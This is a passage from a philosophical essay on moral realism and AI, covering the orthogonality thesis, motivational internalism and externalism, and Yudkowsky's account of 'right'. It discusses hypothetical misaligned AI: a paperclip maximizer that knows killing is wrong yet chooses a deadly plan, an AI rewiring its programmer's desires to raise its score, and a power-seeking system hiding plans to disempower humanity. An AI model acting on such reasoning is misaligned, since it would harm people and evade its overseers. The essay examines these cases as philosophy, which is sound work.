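The difficulty in that exchange applies beyond AI. Suppose agents of roughly equal power do tend to settle on rules against theft and murder. They would then agree on which rules serve them, and a conqueror could also recognise that fact about cooperation. To call this agreement on moral truth, one would have to add that the rules are right for the conqueror too, and the conqueror's interests give it no reason to think so.

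### Why we keep induction and why we keep our morality

In 2008, five years before Hallquist made the comparison, the blogger Scott Alexander, writing as Yvain, raised what may be the best objection to it. Alexander accepted that we can't justify induction, or Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, without relying on them to some extent. But he thought that a full justification must also include a reason for choosing one starting assumption over all the others. His reason for choosing induction was that he suspected the universe really does work that way. He couldn't prove this without using induction, but he thought that some truths have no proof.

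Alexander found nothing similar to say about taste. He quoted, from memory, the lawyer Clarence Darrow's joke that he was glad he hated spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and he hated it. Darrow's only basis for claiming that spinach is bad is that he dislikes it. Likewise, "carrots taste bad" is true according to Yvain's opinions, and Alexander consulted those opinions only because he was Yvain. He thought Yudkowsky's morality was closer to the claim about carrots than to induction, because only a human would pick it from all possible standards of conduct.

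A moral realist could defend morality with the same argument Alexander uses for induction. The realist would say that they suspect cruelty really is wrong and can't prove it without relying on moral beliefs, but that some truths have no proof. The two defences are equally good in form. To explain why the defence of induction is more convincing, we have to look at what else we know about how people came to hold each belief.

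Alexander suggested that natural selection favors minds that use induction. If we put a large group of them into a fairly hostile environment, together with a group that reasons against induction, the first group will last much longer. Yudkowsky had made the same point about brains in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*. The argument assumes a lawful universe, so it won't persuade a mind that reasons against induction. Both writers knew they were using induction to explain why induction works.

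Yudkowsky denied that this was ordinary circular reasoning. To tell the two apart, he asked for a "coherent causal story" about how a mind comes to know something. His example of a claim without one is a sheet of paper stating that everything on it is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. The sheet supports its own claims, but we can't explain how the true mass of helium could have got onto it, so the figure could be correct only by a miraculous coincidence. We do have a causal story for induction, since brains that expected the wrong things tended not to leave descendants.

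Such a story is harder to tell about moral beliefs. Natural selection would have favoured whichever moral feelings helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not those feelings were accurate. Philosophers call this an evolutionary debunking argument. It leaves the realist with more to explain than the physicist has, though it doesn't prove that our moral beliefs are false. Yudkowsky's own explanation depends on what he thinks the word "right" refers to.

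Some participants in the 2013 discussion thought this kind of contrast was exaggerated. When a critic said it was unclear how evidence could ever change a moral belief, another reader replied that if you learn a child is hiding in a barrel, you should become much more confident that you shouldn't use the barrel for target practice. The reader granted that this assumes it is wrong to harm innocent children, but said that we also rely on background beliefs when we revise factual ones. With the wrong background beliefs, evidence can fail to change factual beliefs too, as with the mind that is certain the balls are independent.

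The example shows that evidence can bear on moral questions, but only on some of them. Finding the child changes what you should do with the barrel, but it doesn't test the principle that harming innocent children is wrong. In the case of the coloured balls, the draws can change the background belief, as they did for the mind that gave a rival theory just 1 per cent. A realist who wants the comparison to hold for moral principles has to say what corresponds to the draws. The usual answer is our judgments about particular cases, which sometimes lead us to give up a principle. Someone who shares Alexander's doubts will reply that those judgments also depend on who we are.

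### The same argument among philosophers

Philosophers call a more ambitious version of Hallquist's comparison an argument from analogy, or from "companions in guilt". In *The Normative Web* (2007), Terence Cuneo compares moral facts with epistemic facts, which are facts about what we have reason to believe. He argues that the two are so alike that if there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts either. He also argues that there must be epistemic facts, because someone who denies them can't consistently claim that we have any reason to believe the denial. He concludes that there are moral facts too.

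The puzzle of "grue" helps explain the appeal of this. A thing is grue if it is green and first observed before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not observed before then. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, yet we all expect the ones we find after that date to be green. In a later online discussion, a defender of objective morality asked what makes this the reasonable expectation. A norm requiring everyone to predict green seemed to them no less mysterious than a norm requiring everyone not to be cruel.

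Christopher Cowie rejects the analogy in *Morality and Epistemic Judgement* (2019). He defends the error theory about morality and argues that we can accept it without giving up judgments about evidence. When we say that fossils are evidence of an old Earth, we may mean only that they make an old Earth more probable. That can be true even if nobody is obliged to believe it. If Cowie is right, the error theorist can still have good evidence for the error theory, and Cuneo's argument fails at its first step.

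In Scientific American's *Is Mathematics, like Science, Pluralistic?*, the mathematician Timothy Chow predicts that his colleagues will never reach a consensus on exactly which axioms are true. He thinks this does mathematics little harm, because they agree that whether a theorem follows from given axioms is an objective question. Whether a moral code forbids theft is likewise an objective question, and people can answer it whether or not they follow the code. But people who argue about whether theft is wrong want to know more than what follows from a code.

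Justin Clarke-Doane develops this difference in *Morality and Mathematics* (2020). He argues that we have no better grounds for believing in mathematical facts than in moral ones, which Hallquist would welcome. But he also argues that the two subjects differ in what is left to disagree about when the facts are known. Euclid's parallel postulate is true of flat space and false of some curved spaces, and geometers doing pure mathematics have nothing more to argue about once they know this. If we discovered that an act is right by one standard and wrong by another, and that both standards describe their own facts equally well, we would still have to decide whether to do it.

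### What the comparison proves

In the discussion of Hallquist's post, a sceptic unkindly summarised the case for moral realism as follows: we have failed to justify induction, Occam's razor or modus ponens, and those seem objective and true; we have also failed to justify our moral beliefs; therefore our moral beliefs are objective and true. The reader who had used the example of the child in the barrel answered that nobody was arguing this. Comparing moral beliefs with those principles was a reply to one argument against realism, not an attempt to prove realism to a sceptic.

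The sceptic then complained, correctly, that the same reply would defend any belief, however poorly supported. Astrologers can't convince every possible mind, but neither can astronomers, so that failure is no objection to astrology. We reject astrology because its predictions fail. Hallquist's argument removes one bad reason for thinking that morality isn't objective, but it doesn't address any other reason.

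The reader did have positive reasons for believing in moral truths. Such truths were central to the reader's understanding of the world, and some moral inferences seemed almost as obvious as inductive ones. The sceptic didn't think this put morality on a level with logic. Nobody has a workable alternative to modus ponens, but the sceptic got along well without believing that their own values were objective truths.

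Another participant doubted that it was so easy. Albert thinks Charlie has committed a terrible sin and deserves severe punishment, while Brenda thinks he has done nothing serious and should go free. Charlie can't be both in jail and out of it. The sceptic answered that there is no objective fact about what Charlie deserves, and that people will argue, vote for laws that match their values, and punish him or not. The other participant agreed that this is how punishment happens, but said it doesn't explain what could justify punishment.

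## Separate knowing what is right from being moved by it

Many people think that someone who understands that cruelty is wrong will want to avoid it. If they are right, a brilliant mind that hears the whole case against cruelty and stays indifferent is a problem for moral realism, even though a creationist who rejects the evidence is no problem for geology. So whether Yudkowsky's two claims fit together depends on how knowing what is right relates to wanting to do it.

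### Four statements that can't all be true

The clash comes from four statements, each of which sounds plausible by itself:

1. There are moral truths, and they are the same for every mind.
2. Any competent reasoner can learn them by argument.
3. Whoever learns a moral truth wants, at least a little, to act on it.
4. Some possible competent reasoners would never want to do what is right, whatever arguments they heard.

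Suppose it is a moral truth that killing people to make paperclips from the iron in their blood is wrong. Suppose also that no argument could make a particular paperclip maximizer want to do what is right. The maximizer is a competent reasoner, so some argument can teach it that the killing is wrong. Once it has learned this, it wants, at least a little, not to kill. An argument has then made it want to do what is right, which contradicts the second assumption.

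Giving up any one of the statements removes the contradiction. If there are no moral truths, the AI has nothing to learn. If every competent reasoner would eventually be persuaded, as the people Yudkowsky was arguing against hoped, there is no indifferent AI. The other two solutions keep both the moral truths and the indifferent AI. Either the AI can't learn that killing is wrong, however well it reasons about everything else, or it can learn this without caring.

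Yudkowsky chooses the last of these. In a later exchange on LessWrong, he called himself a moral cognitivist and said that statements about what one should do can be true or false, but that very few possible minds care which. He wrote that paperclip maximizers would agree with us about what should be done, but "they just wouldn't care, because they aren't built to do what they should". He added that they would not ordinarily bother to work it out. His claim is about what such an AI could learn, and it does not settle what the word "wrong" refers to when the AI uses it.

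His two claims are therefore consistent. An act can be wrong, and a mind can know it is wrong, even if no argument would persuade that mind to oppose it.

Yudkowsky's August remark about logically omniscient reasoners also fits, because such a reasoner has to agree that human morality is not arbitrary but doesn't have to adopt it. In the same essay, he imagines humans and Pebblesorters agreeing on all the facts about each other, including that sorting pebbles is arbitrary by the human standard but not by the Pebblesorters' standard. A Pebblesorter who accepted all this would still sort pebbles.

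Even a logically omniscient mind would need evidence to learn what humans mean by "arbitrary", since that is a fact about humans. But it could have that evidence and still prefer pebbles.

### Why an indifferent mind is possible

Yudkowsky's June essay doesn't show that a competent reasoner could be indifferent to morality. In his physical argument, a mind rejects a given conclusion because its builder tampered with its reasoning. A builder could tamper with its decisions instead, but that would only show that a mind can be made to act strangely at one moment, not that it could plan well for years in pursuit of a goal unrelated to morality.

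The orthogonality thesis fills the gap, and the usual argument for it starts with an offer of payment. A comment on *How many philosophers accept the orthogonality thesis*, a LessWrong post of June 2018, quotes a version from the reference site Arbital. Suppose aliens offered you a huge sum to make as many paperclips as possible. You don't care about paperclips, but you could work out how to make a great many, and a more intelligent version of you could do even better. Nothing in those calculations depends on your wanting the money. So someone could build a mind that uses the same methods of calculation but wants paperclips for their own sake, and it should be at least as good at making them as you were.

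We also need a reason to think that no moral argument would change this mind's goal. The simplest design gives every plan a score:

score of a plan = sum, over its possible outcomes, of (probability of the outcome × number of paperclips in it)

The AI carries out the plan with the highest score. An argument can change its beliefs, and therefore the probabilities in the formula, but the formula still counts only paperclips. Suppose the AI is choosing between a harmless plan certain to produce 1,000 paperclips and a deadly one certain to produce 1,200.

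| What the AI believes | Harmless plan | Deadly plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both plans will work | 1,000 | 1,200 | Deadly |
| Both will work, and killing is wrong | 1,000 | 1,200 | Deadly |
| Killing is wrong, and the victims have a 30 per cent chance of stopping production entirely | 1,000 | 840 | Harmless |

Neither score changes when the AI learns that killing is wrong. If it learns that people resist being killed, the score for killing drops, and the AI spares them only because doing so leads to more paperclips.

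Arbital distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the orthogonality thesis. In the weak form, for any goal one could feasibly work towards, some possible agent pursues it. In the strong form, building such an agent is no harder than the goal itself makes it, so the agent needn't be twisted, inefficient or unable to examine its own motives. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending the bare possibility and then writing as if they had shown that intelligence and motivation have almost nothing to do with each other. The criticism is fair, and it matters for estimating how dangerous AI will be. But we need only the weak form here, because a single possible indifferent reasoner is enough to make the four statements contradict each other.

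Goals and beliefs also constrain each other, but this doesn't matter much, for the same reason. A commenter on *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, another recent LessWrong post, objected that some goals don't fit into a world-model that is too simple. A mind with no concept of wire can't want paperclips. This rules out some combinations of intelligence and goal, but not a very intelligent mind with a simple goal.

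A realist might object that being able to imagine a mind proves little. We can also imagine a brilliant creationist, but we should expect a sufficiently capable AI to discover that evolution happened. If it can discover truths of mathematics, perhaps it can discover moral truths in the same way. This is a reasonable argument that the AI would learn what is right, but it gives no reason to think the AI would then add a term for human lives to its formula.

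### Whether a moral judgment has to motivate

The formula separates what the AI believes from what it wants, which commits it to one side of an old philosophical dispute. On the theory of motivation named after David Hume, belief alone never makes anyone act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives the usual reason: beliefs are supposed to fit the world, whereas desires are supposed to make the world fit them. A belief that conflicts with the facts is defective, but a desire for something you don't have is not. Opponents such as Thomas Nagel and John McDowell reply that some beliefs can motivate by themselves, so believing that you ought to keep a promise can be enough to move you to keep it.

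Internalists think that moral judgment and motivation are necessarily connected. Michael Smith argues for such a connection in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Suppose Jones thinks abortion is wrong and joins protests outside a clinic. If someone then persuades her that it is permissible, we would expect her to stop protesting. In general, we expect people's motives to change along with their moral judgments.

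Smith thought that externalists could explain this only by saying that good people have a general desire to do whatever is right. On that account, Jones wanted to stop abortions because he thought it was right, and lost interest when he stopped thinking so. Smith called such a desire "a fetish or moral vice". He said that good people care directly about justice or their friends, not just about doing whatever turns out to be right.

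Externalists answer that a person can both want to be moral and care about other people directly. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir adds that a desire to be moral might lead someone to help a stranger, and that the concern for the stranger can then continue without that desire. This seems enough to answer Smith, since a doctor who takes up a cause out of duty often comes to care about the patients.

Externalists' main example is the amoralist, who makes moral judgments and is entirely unmoved by them. The philosopher David Brink argued that such a person is possible, so the connection between judgment and motive depends on desires a person might lack. Shambhavi Shankar, defending Smith, replies that Brink confuses having a motive with acting on it, since an amoralist who judges an act right and doesn't do it may still have felt some pull towards it.

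That reply works for people, whose faint motives are hard to detect, but not for the paperclip maximizer, because we specified how it makes decisions, and it has no motive to spare anyone except to get more paperclips. An internalist can still deny that the AI has made a moral judgment. The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that people sometimes use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense, to report what other people condemn, as when a criminal hoping for a lighter sentence tells the judge that what he did was "wrong". On this view, the AI can say which acts humans call wrong, and why, but can't itself judge that anything is wrong.

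So the externalist says that the AI knows killing is wrong and doesn't care, while the internalist says that it doesn't really know, because it doesn't care. They agree about what it can predict and what it will say and do, and both descriptions avoid the contradiction among the four statements. Yudkowsky's claims would therefore be consistent even if internalism were true, but he would have to stop saying that the AI agrees with us about morality.

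Most internalists now allow for exceptions, because a depressed or exhausted person may judge that they ought to help and feel no motive to do so. Smith requires a motive only in people who are practically rational. He takes a moral judgment to be a belief about what one has reason to do, so someone who judges that they ought to help but has no motive to help is irrational by their own standards. If the paperclip maximizer never concludes that it has a reason to spare anyone, it isn't irrational in this way, but it also hasn't made what Smith would call a moral judgment.

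Other internalists say that a moral judgment doesn't have to motivate the person making it, as long as it is connected to motivation in her past or in her community. They say a retired volunteer who has stopped caring about other people can still judge that a life of service is good, because she once cared or because such judgments usually motivate people in her community. If the connection to a community is enough, an AI that learned its moral vocabulary from us might make genuine moral judgments without ever having cared. But a planet that had only ever contained paperclip maximizers would have no moral judgments, however its inhabitants used the word "wrong".

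*Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* (Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues, 2011) reports a study in which Shaun Nichols asked people without philosophical training about psychopaths. Most said that a psychopath can understand moral requirements without being motivated to follow them. *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?* (Strandberg and Björklund) likewise found surprisingly little support among laypeople for the best-known forms of internalism. Adina Roskies pointed to patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, who pass tests of moral reasoning but seem not to be moved by moral considerations. Critics doubt both that these patients really have moral beliefs and that they really lack moral motives.

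Professional philosophers are almost evenly divided between internalism and externalism. Of the 1,429 who answered the question in a 2020 survey described in PhilPapers' *Moral motivation*, about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism and 39 per cent externalism, while 12 per cent were undecided and 6 per cent thought the question too unclear to answer. Among comparable departments, support for internalism fell from 35 per cent in 2009 to 30 per cent in 2020, and support for externalism rose from 30 to 33 per cent. These shares are lower because they also count people who skipped the question or didn't know the subject well enough.

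Like many cognitivists, Yudkowsky combines belief in moral truths with externalism. According to Björklund and colleagues, externalism is the most common answer cognitivists give to Hume's challenge.

A LessWrong post of June 2018 estimated how many philosophers accept the orthogonality thesis from the 2009 survey, which had not asked about it. The post assumed that anyone who rejects the thesis must be both a moral realist and an internalist, since they would expect every sufficiently intelligent agent to discover the moral truth and act on it. Among respondents who had made their answers public and held a definite view, it counted everyone who did not hold both positions as accepting the thesis, which gave a figure of 66 per cent.

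Commenters objected that realism and internalism are not enough to refute orthogonality. The refutation also assumes that every sufficiently intelligent agent can discover the moral truth, which a realist can deny. Another commenter suspected that many philosophers had only humans in mind when they answered the question about motivation. Some people also reject orthogonality for reasons unrelated to morality. The British philosopher Nick Land, for example, thinks that intelligent agents end up pursuing survival, resources and greater intelligence for their own sake. The post's author agreed that these objections mattered and widened the estimate to between 50 and 80 per cent. Even that is generous, given how much of it is inferred from questions about other topics.

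### Two meanings of "compelling"

The 2008 commenter who held that a moral code has to compel an agent to act wrote under the name Jadagul. Somebody had asked whether everyone who rejects universally compelling arguments is a relativist, and Jadagul replied, "Yeah, pretty much." The reasoning went roughly like this:

1. A moral absolutist believes in a code that is "rightly binding and compelling" for every agent of some kind, such as every human or every self-aware agent.
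2. No argument compels every agent, so no instruction to act does either.
3. So there is no absolute moral code.
4. Which code compels an agent depends on the agent, so morality is relative to the agent.

A moral code can motivate people, or it can apply to them whether or not it motivates them, and Jadagul's "compelling" covers both. Tax law does not motivate a determined tax evader, but the evader still owes the money. Yudkowsky's claim is about motivation, and it shows at most that no code motivates every agent. The absolutist believes in a code that applies to every agent, and can admit that many agents ignore it.

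Jadagul's second step also draws a conclusion about the agents an absolutist means from a claim about all physical minds, without enough support. There could still be a moral code for self-aware agents even if no argument works on a program that prints 3. Jadagul needs the orthogonality thesis, or something like it, to rule out a code that motivates all self-aware agents.

The last step has a similar weakness. The fact that different codes motivate different agents doesn't show that different moral claims are true for them. Likewise, patients' tastes and fears affect which medicine they will swallow, but we don't conclude that they also affect which medicine will cure them.

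Jadagul considered limiting the code to human beings, and thought that if humans had enough in common for one code to compel them all, one could plausibly claim to be an objectivist. Jadagul rejected this because people's moral codes differ in their details. But differences in what people find compelling are again evidence about their motives, and showing that none of those people is mistaken would require a further argument.

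One can repair the argument by adding the premise that a code applies only to agents it could motivate. That premise is a serious philosophical position, and pointing out an ambiguity doesn't refute it.

### Whether morality must have authority over everyone

The British philosopher Bernard Williams held a similar view about reasons. Roughly, he thought a person has a reason to do something only if deliberating from the desires and concerns they already have could motivate them to do it. One of his examples was a man who treats his wife badly and, however long he thinks about it, doesn't care. Williams was willing to call the man selfish and brutal, but not to say he had a reason to treat her better.

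If Williams is right, the paperclip maximizer has no reason to spare anyone. Whether killing would still be wrong for it depends on whether moral requirements must give everyone they apply to a reason to obey them. Philippa Foot, another British philosopher, argued in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972) that they need not. She compared morality with etiquette. The etiquette of her day required a third-person reply to a third-person invitation, and the rule applied even to people who found it silly. But someone who broke it because they saw no point in it was not being irrational. Foot thought the same could be true of an amoral person, so we can call that person wicked without calling them inconsistent. She later gave up this view, but it still shows how morality could apply to everyone without giving everyone a reason to obey it.

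Many people feel that a morality like this lacks the most important feature of morality. For Kant, a moral requirement differs from advice because it binds every rational agent, whatever that agent wants. A Kantian can grant that "killing is wrong" is true in Yudkowsky's sense, and that the paperclip maximizer knows it. But if this gives the AI no reason to stop, the Kantian will say that Yudkowsky is using "wrong" to mean something other than morally wrong.

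The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie demanded even more. He thought that an objectively good thing would have "to-be-pursuedness" built into it, so that anyone who knew about it would pursue it. Plato had described something similar in the *Republic*, where philosophers who have seen the Form of the Good can be trusted with unlimited power because that knowledge overrules every contrary wish. Mackie agreed that objective values would have to be like this, but he didn't believe that anything so strange existed, so he concluded that our moral claims are false. On his view, if a paperclip maximizer knew what was good and ignored it, that good would not be objective.

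Few philosophers accept Mackie's demand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is a mistake to suppose that realists are committed to that demand, since a person may grasp a moral fact and be too weak-willed to act on it, or have a character that keeps the fact from moving them at all. Ordinary usage seems to support this. When we learn that nothing could have made a murderer care about his victims, we don't withdraw the claim that he shouldn't have killed them.

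Kant's demand is harder to dismiss because it concerns what the murderer had reason to do, and it's much less clear what ordinary usage implies about that. Some people who say "he shouldn't have" surely mean that he was making a mistake, not just that he broke a rule that matters to the rest of us. If they are right about what moral words mean, Yudkowsky's position is consistent only because it leaves out part of what they call morality.

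A reader called komponisto put a practical version of this complaint to Yudkowsky in 2008. Komponisto argued that the whole point of morality is to arbitrate between beings with different interests, such as humans and Pebblesorters, and that if it can't, force will decide their conflicts. Yudkowsky's account does imply that humans are better than Pebblesorters, and the Pebblesorters could work out that this follows from the meaning of "better". But they would have no reason to let that judgment settle the conflict, just as we would have no reason to accept theirs. So komponisto is right that Yudkowsky's account doesn't make morality an arbiter that both sides must respect.

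### What an AI could do with a moral truth

People who expect an AI to work out morality by itself need it both to learn what is right and to want to do it. One early commenter on *No Universally Compelling Arguments* thought it would be a very big mistake to build an AI that maximizes a fixed goal, because it could never change its mind about an ethical question. An AI that can revise its goals avoids this problem, but its builders must still decide what makes it revise them and in which direction.

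*Against Coercion* (November 2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that humans and AI will come to share the same values. It doesn't claim certainty, because nobody knows what the moral truths are or how to discover them. But it also says that if realism is true, a future AI that is "a genuine moral agent" will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to.

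Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "genuine moral agent" means. If it means an agent that acts on the moral truths it knows, the conclusion follows trivially, and we have no reason to expect that a capable AI will be one. If it means an agent that understands moral truths and can be held responsible for its actions, the conclusion doesn't follow, since people are moral agents in that sense and often do what they know is wrong. The paper itself points out that we can break moral laws, unlike physical ones.

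*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) draws these distinctions more carefully. It argues that we can say an AI must form moral intentions to have an ethics of its own without committing ourselves to internalism. Intention and motivation are separate too, because someone can feel compassion for homeless people without forming a plan to help them. So an AI could fail to do what is right because it doesn't know what is right, knows but doesn't care, or cares but never forms a plan.

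Tests of what language models say about ethics mostly measure what the models know. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) compares models' decisions with those of robots and AIs in fiction. It reports that in the paperclip scenario the model understood nuance, ethics and human intentions, and takes this as evidence against the orthogonality thesis. But the thesis allows a paperclip maximizer to understand all of this, and the maximizer would be dangerous partly because it understood people so well.

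The paper's data may explain why the mistake is tempting. A language model labelled the reasons for bad decisions in 13,058 moments from 783 works of science fiction. The most common reason, at 14.8 per cent, was that the machine had misinterpreted its instructions, while a lack of empathy accounted for only 0.5 per cent. Readers who grew up on these stories will expect a machine to be dangerous because it misunderstands.

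*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a similar test. Its author told a language model to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving every living human tumours to speed up the research. The model refused at once and gave the right moral reasons. This is good evidence against the old fear that an AI would be too literal-minded to see what is wrong with such a plan. It is weaker evidence about what motivates the model. The paper acknowledges elsewhere that a system hoping to disempower humanity would be unlikely to announce its plans.

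Some recent critics dispute the separation of intelligence from goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between the abilities an agent uses to reach its goals and the values that select those goals. The paper says classical decision theory takes this separation for granted. That may be a good reason to doubt that evolved or trained minds will resemble the formula with its fixed count of paperclips, but it doesn't show that nobody could build a mind that did.

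Another LessWrong post, *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*, argues that the usual argument holds for an AI's final goal but is weak when applied to how the AI pursues that goal. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips might well keep promises and avoid violence while pursuing it. But unless it cares about the people concerned, it has no reason to keep a promise when breaking it would produce more paperclips.

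*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 LessWrong essay that draws on Nick Land, is the most thorough of these criticisms, and it concedes nearly everything Yudkowsky needs. It grants that a mind can understand human morality perfectly without adopting it, that no argument compels every mind, and that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible. But it denies that training, self-improvement and competition are likely to produce such a mind.

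The argument is that keeping a petty goal, such as making paperclips, burdens an AI. As its understanding of physics changes, it has to keep translating its new concepts back into the human idea of a paperclip. It has to treat paperclips as its ultimate purpose even after learning that the goal is an accident of its training, and refuse changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. Meanwhile, it has to compete with agents that pursue intelligence and power directly, without these burdens. The essay draws a parallel with people, whose inherited drives for status and exploration have led them to build rockets, develop category theory and ruin their lives over chess.

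The obvious reply is that a paperclip maximizer can also pursue intelligence and power, as long as they help it make paperclips. The essay accepts this point but says it doesn't settle which motives would survive repeated self-modification and competition. One commenter had a different doubt, noting that ants are enormously successful without being clever, and that a world of agents that need few resources and copy themselves quickly might favour huge numbers of simple ones. Another said they had thought a great deal about orthogonality and couldn't tell who was supposed to hold the view the essay attacks, since writers on LessWrong had long discussed how a mind's goals might shift as its concepts change.

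Even if the essay is right, the winners of this competition would want more intelligence, and the essay says explicitly that they needn't be kind to humans. Such a mind could know that killing is wrong and care no more about it than the paperclip maximizer does.

According to the essay, the most important objection is that a single AI with a petty goal, such as making paperclips, might defeat all its rivals early, leaving no competition to weed the goal out. The essay replies that keeping that position would still take enormous intelligence, because the AI would have to repair itself, control its descendants and anticipate threats it can't fully model. That is a reason to expect the AI to stay intelligent, but not much of a reason to expect it to lose interest in paperclips, since all that work would protect them.

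## Work out what the word "right" refers to

Yudkowsky said that a paperclip maximizer would agree with us about what should be done but not care. This can be true only if we and the AI mean the same thing by "should", and if its indifference doesn't change what the word refers to. So he needs an account of moral words on which nobody can make an act right by wanting it, and he modeled his account on arithmetic.

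### Heaps of 91 pebbles

The Pebblesorters first appeared in a fable, *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, in August 2008. They think that nothing matters except building correct heaps and scattering incorrect ones, but they can't explain what makes a heap correct. Their early heaps were small, with 23 or 29 pebbles. Then a ruler called Biko built a heap of 91 and proclaimed it correct, and his admirers built more. Over several centuries, educated Pebblesorters came to feel that 91 was a mistake, and in the end they scattered every such heap, including Biko's own.

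Much later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957 pebbles. A philosopher ended it by setting a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19, which persuaded even the philosopher's own country to stop building heaps of 1,957.

The fable never mentions prime numbers, and at least one early reader didn't notice the connection until someone else mentioned it. A prime number can be divided evenly only by 1 and itself. Neither 91 nor 1,957 is prime, since 91 = 7 × 13 and 1,957 = 19 × 103. The philosopher had displayed the factors.

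Biko's followers sincerely believed in their heaps, but this didn't make 91 prime, and 91 still wouldn't be prime if every human believed in those heaps too. The fable's sceptics, the Heap Relativists, infer from the long history of disagreement that nothing makes 91 incorrect and that opinion has only drifted. A reader who has spotted the primes can see that the Relativists are wrong, because the Pebblesorters were arguing about something definite all along, although none of them could have said what it was. One commenter noted that a superintelligent AI would realise that the Pebblesorters were talking about primes even if they never did.

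Yudkowsky thinks "right" works for us much as "correct" works for the Pebblesorters. They can't make murder right by preferring a world with more heaps in it, just as we can't make 91 prime by approving of it. He also makes the less obvious claim that we couldn't make murder right by coming to prefer it.

### A function nobody can write down

Nobody can define rightness in a short sentence, the way they can define a prime number. In *The Meaning of Right*, published in late July 2008, Yudkowsky says that replacing the word "should" with what it stands for would produce a very long sentence. It would cover whether everyone in a situation survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, whether justice has been done, and many other things. It would also include the moral arguments that would change our minds if we heard them. On this view, our present values approximate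 the ones we would hold after hearing all those arguments, to the extent that the arguments lead to a consistent result.

A property that our brains compute can still belong to the acts we judge. Yudkowsky asks us to imagine people who don't know how to count or divide, but who look at a group of objects and automatically perceive the remainder when their number is divided by 5. Seventeen stones look "remainder-2-ish" to them, as two stones do. They would be mistaken if they thought remainders were an extra physical ingredient, like electric charge. But the remainder for seventeen stones really is 2, and anyone who says it is 3 is wrong.

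What matters most is whether the function has a place in it for a person. We can write the two possibilities like this:

- right(person, act): look up this person's values, whatever they are, and apply them to the act
- right(act): apply one particular set of values to the act

On the first reading, the answer can change when the person changes, even if the act and its effects stay the same. Yudkowsky says he uses "right" in the second way. Human brains happen to compute the function, but the function doesn't refer to what any brain computes.

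The philosopher Toby Ord suggested summarizing this view as the claim that "I should X" means I would attempt X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected the summary in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (August 2008), using the example of an AI instructed to do what its programmer wants. Suppose the AI scores a world by how much it contains of what the programmer wants and how strongly the programmer wants it. If what the programmer wants now is hard to get, the AI can score higher by altering the programmer to crave something plentiful, such as iron atoms, and then supplying it. We don't regard that as a good future, so we can't be judging futures only by whether people get what they want in them.

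Yudkowsky made the same point with two calculators. When you press 2, + and 3, one calculates the sum of 2 and 3, and the other calculates what it will itself display when you press those keys. The first can malfunction and give a wrong answer, but the second would be correct whether it displayed 5, 7 or 400, because it is calculating only its own output. He thinks that when we wonder what we should do, we are like the first calculator, although we can't read our own circuits and so can't state the question we are asking.

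This reply is slightly unfair to Ord, because his summary refers to what I would attempt if fully informed, and a drug that makes me crave iron doesn't inform me of anything. But it does show that Ord's version is about me, while Yudkowsky's is about the people my act affects.

### Water and H2O

People can use a word without knowing what it refers to, and philosophers have terms for describing this. The German logician Gottlob Frege distinguished a word's sense, the way it presents something, from its reference, the thing itself. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but present it differently, which is why astronomers had to discover that the morning star is the evening star.

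The American philosopher Saul Kripke introduced the idea of a rigid designator, a word that refers to the same thing in every possible situation we use it to describe. "Eight" is a rigid designator, unlike "the number of planets". If the solar system had formed with nine planets, the number of planets would have been odd, but eight would still have been even.

"Water" is supposed to be rigid too. People used the word for thousands of years before chemists found that water is H2O, and they identified the liquid by its look and taste and by where they found it. In one thought experiment, another planet's rivers contain a different liquid, XYZ, that looks and tastes the same. Most philosophers who discuss the case say that those rivers contain no water. How water looks helped us attach the word to H2O, but it isn't what the word means. If the planet's inhabitants call XYZ "water", they aren't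 mistaken, because their word refers to XYZ.

The philosopher Richard Chappell, one of Yudkowsky's most persistent critics, used this vocabulary to summarize the theory, and other readers found his summary very helpful. He wrote that "right" means roughly "promotes X, Y and Z", where these are things like happiness and freedom, and that it means this because the speaker desires them. So our desires attach the word to its object, as the look of water did for "water", but a person who calls an act right isn't talking about desires. In the discussion ChrisHallquist began in 2013, Tyrrell McAllister explained why the theory needs the rigidity. If we say only that "good" means what humanity would want on reflection, someone will ask whether other things would be good if humanity had wanted them, and Yudkowsky wants the answer to be no.

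The comparison also helps answer an argument by the philosopher G. E. Moore. Moore observed that if somebody identifies goodness with a natural property, such as being pleasant, we can always ask whether things with that property really are good. He concluded that goodness is not that property. But people could once have sensibly asked whether water was really H2O, even though it is. Yudkowsky gives a similar answer in *The Meaning of Right*. "That big function" and "right" both refer to one computation, so if we could write it out in place of each phrase, "that big function is right" would mean only that A = A. The question feels open because we can't write the computation out. He later added that it would still feel open even if somebody gave us the complete formula, because we have no way of recognising our own sense of rightness in it.

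So Moore's argument doesn't prove that such an identity is impossible. That doesn't show that Yudkowsky has found the correct one, and he has no equivalent of the experiments chemists used to show that water is H2O.

### A pill that makes murder seem right

*The Meaning of Right* tests the theory on someone who has swallowed a pill that makes them want to kill people. Yudkowsky says it would still be wrong for this person to kill. He writes that he might kill if somebody slipped him the pill, but that something other than morality would then be controlling his actions.

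Suppose an ordinary human, a human who has taken the pill, and a Pebblesorter who has learned English each say "Murder is right." Let F be the function that "right" refers to when the ordinary human says it. F depends on survival, happiness, freedom and the rest.

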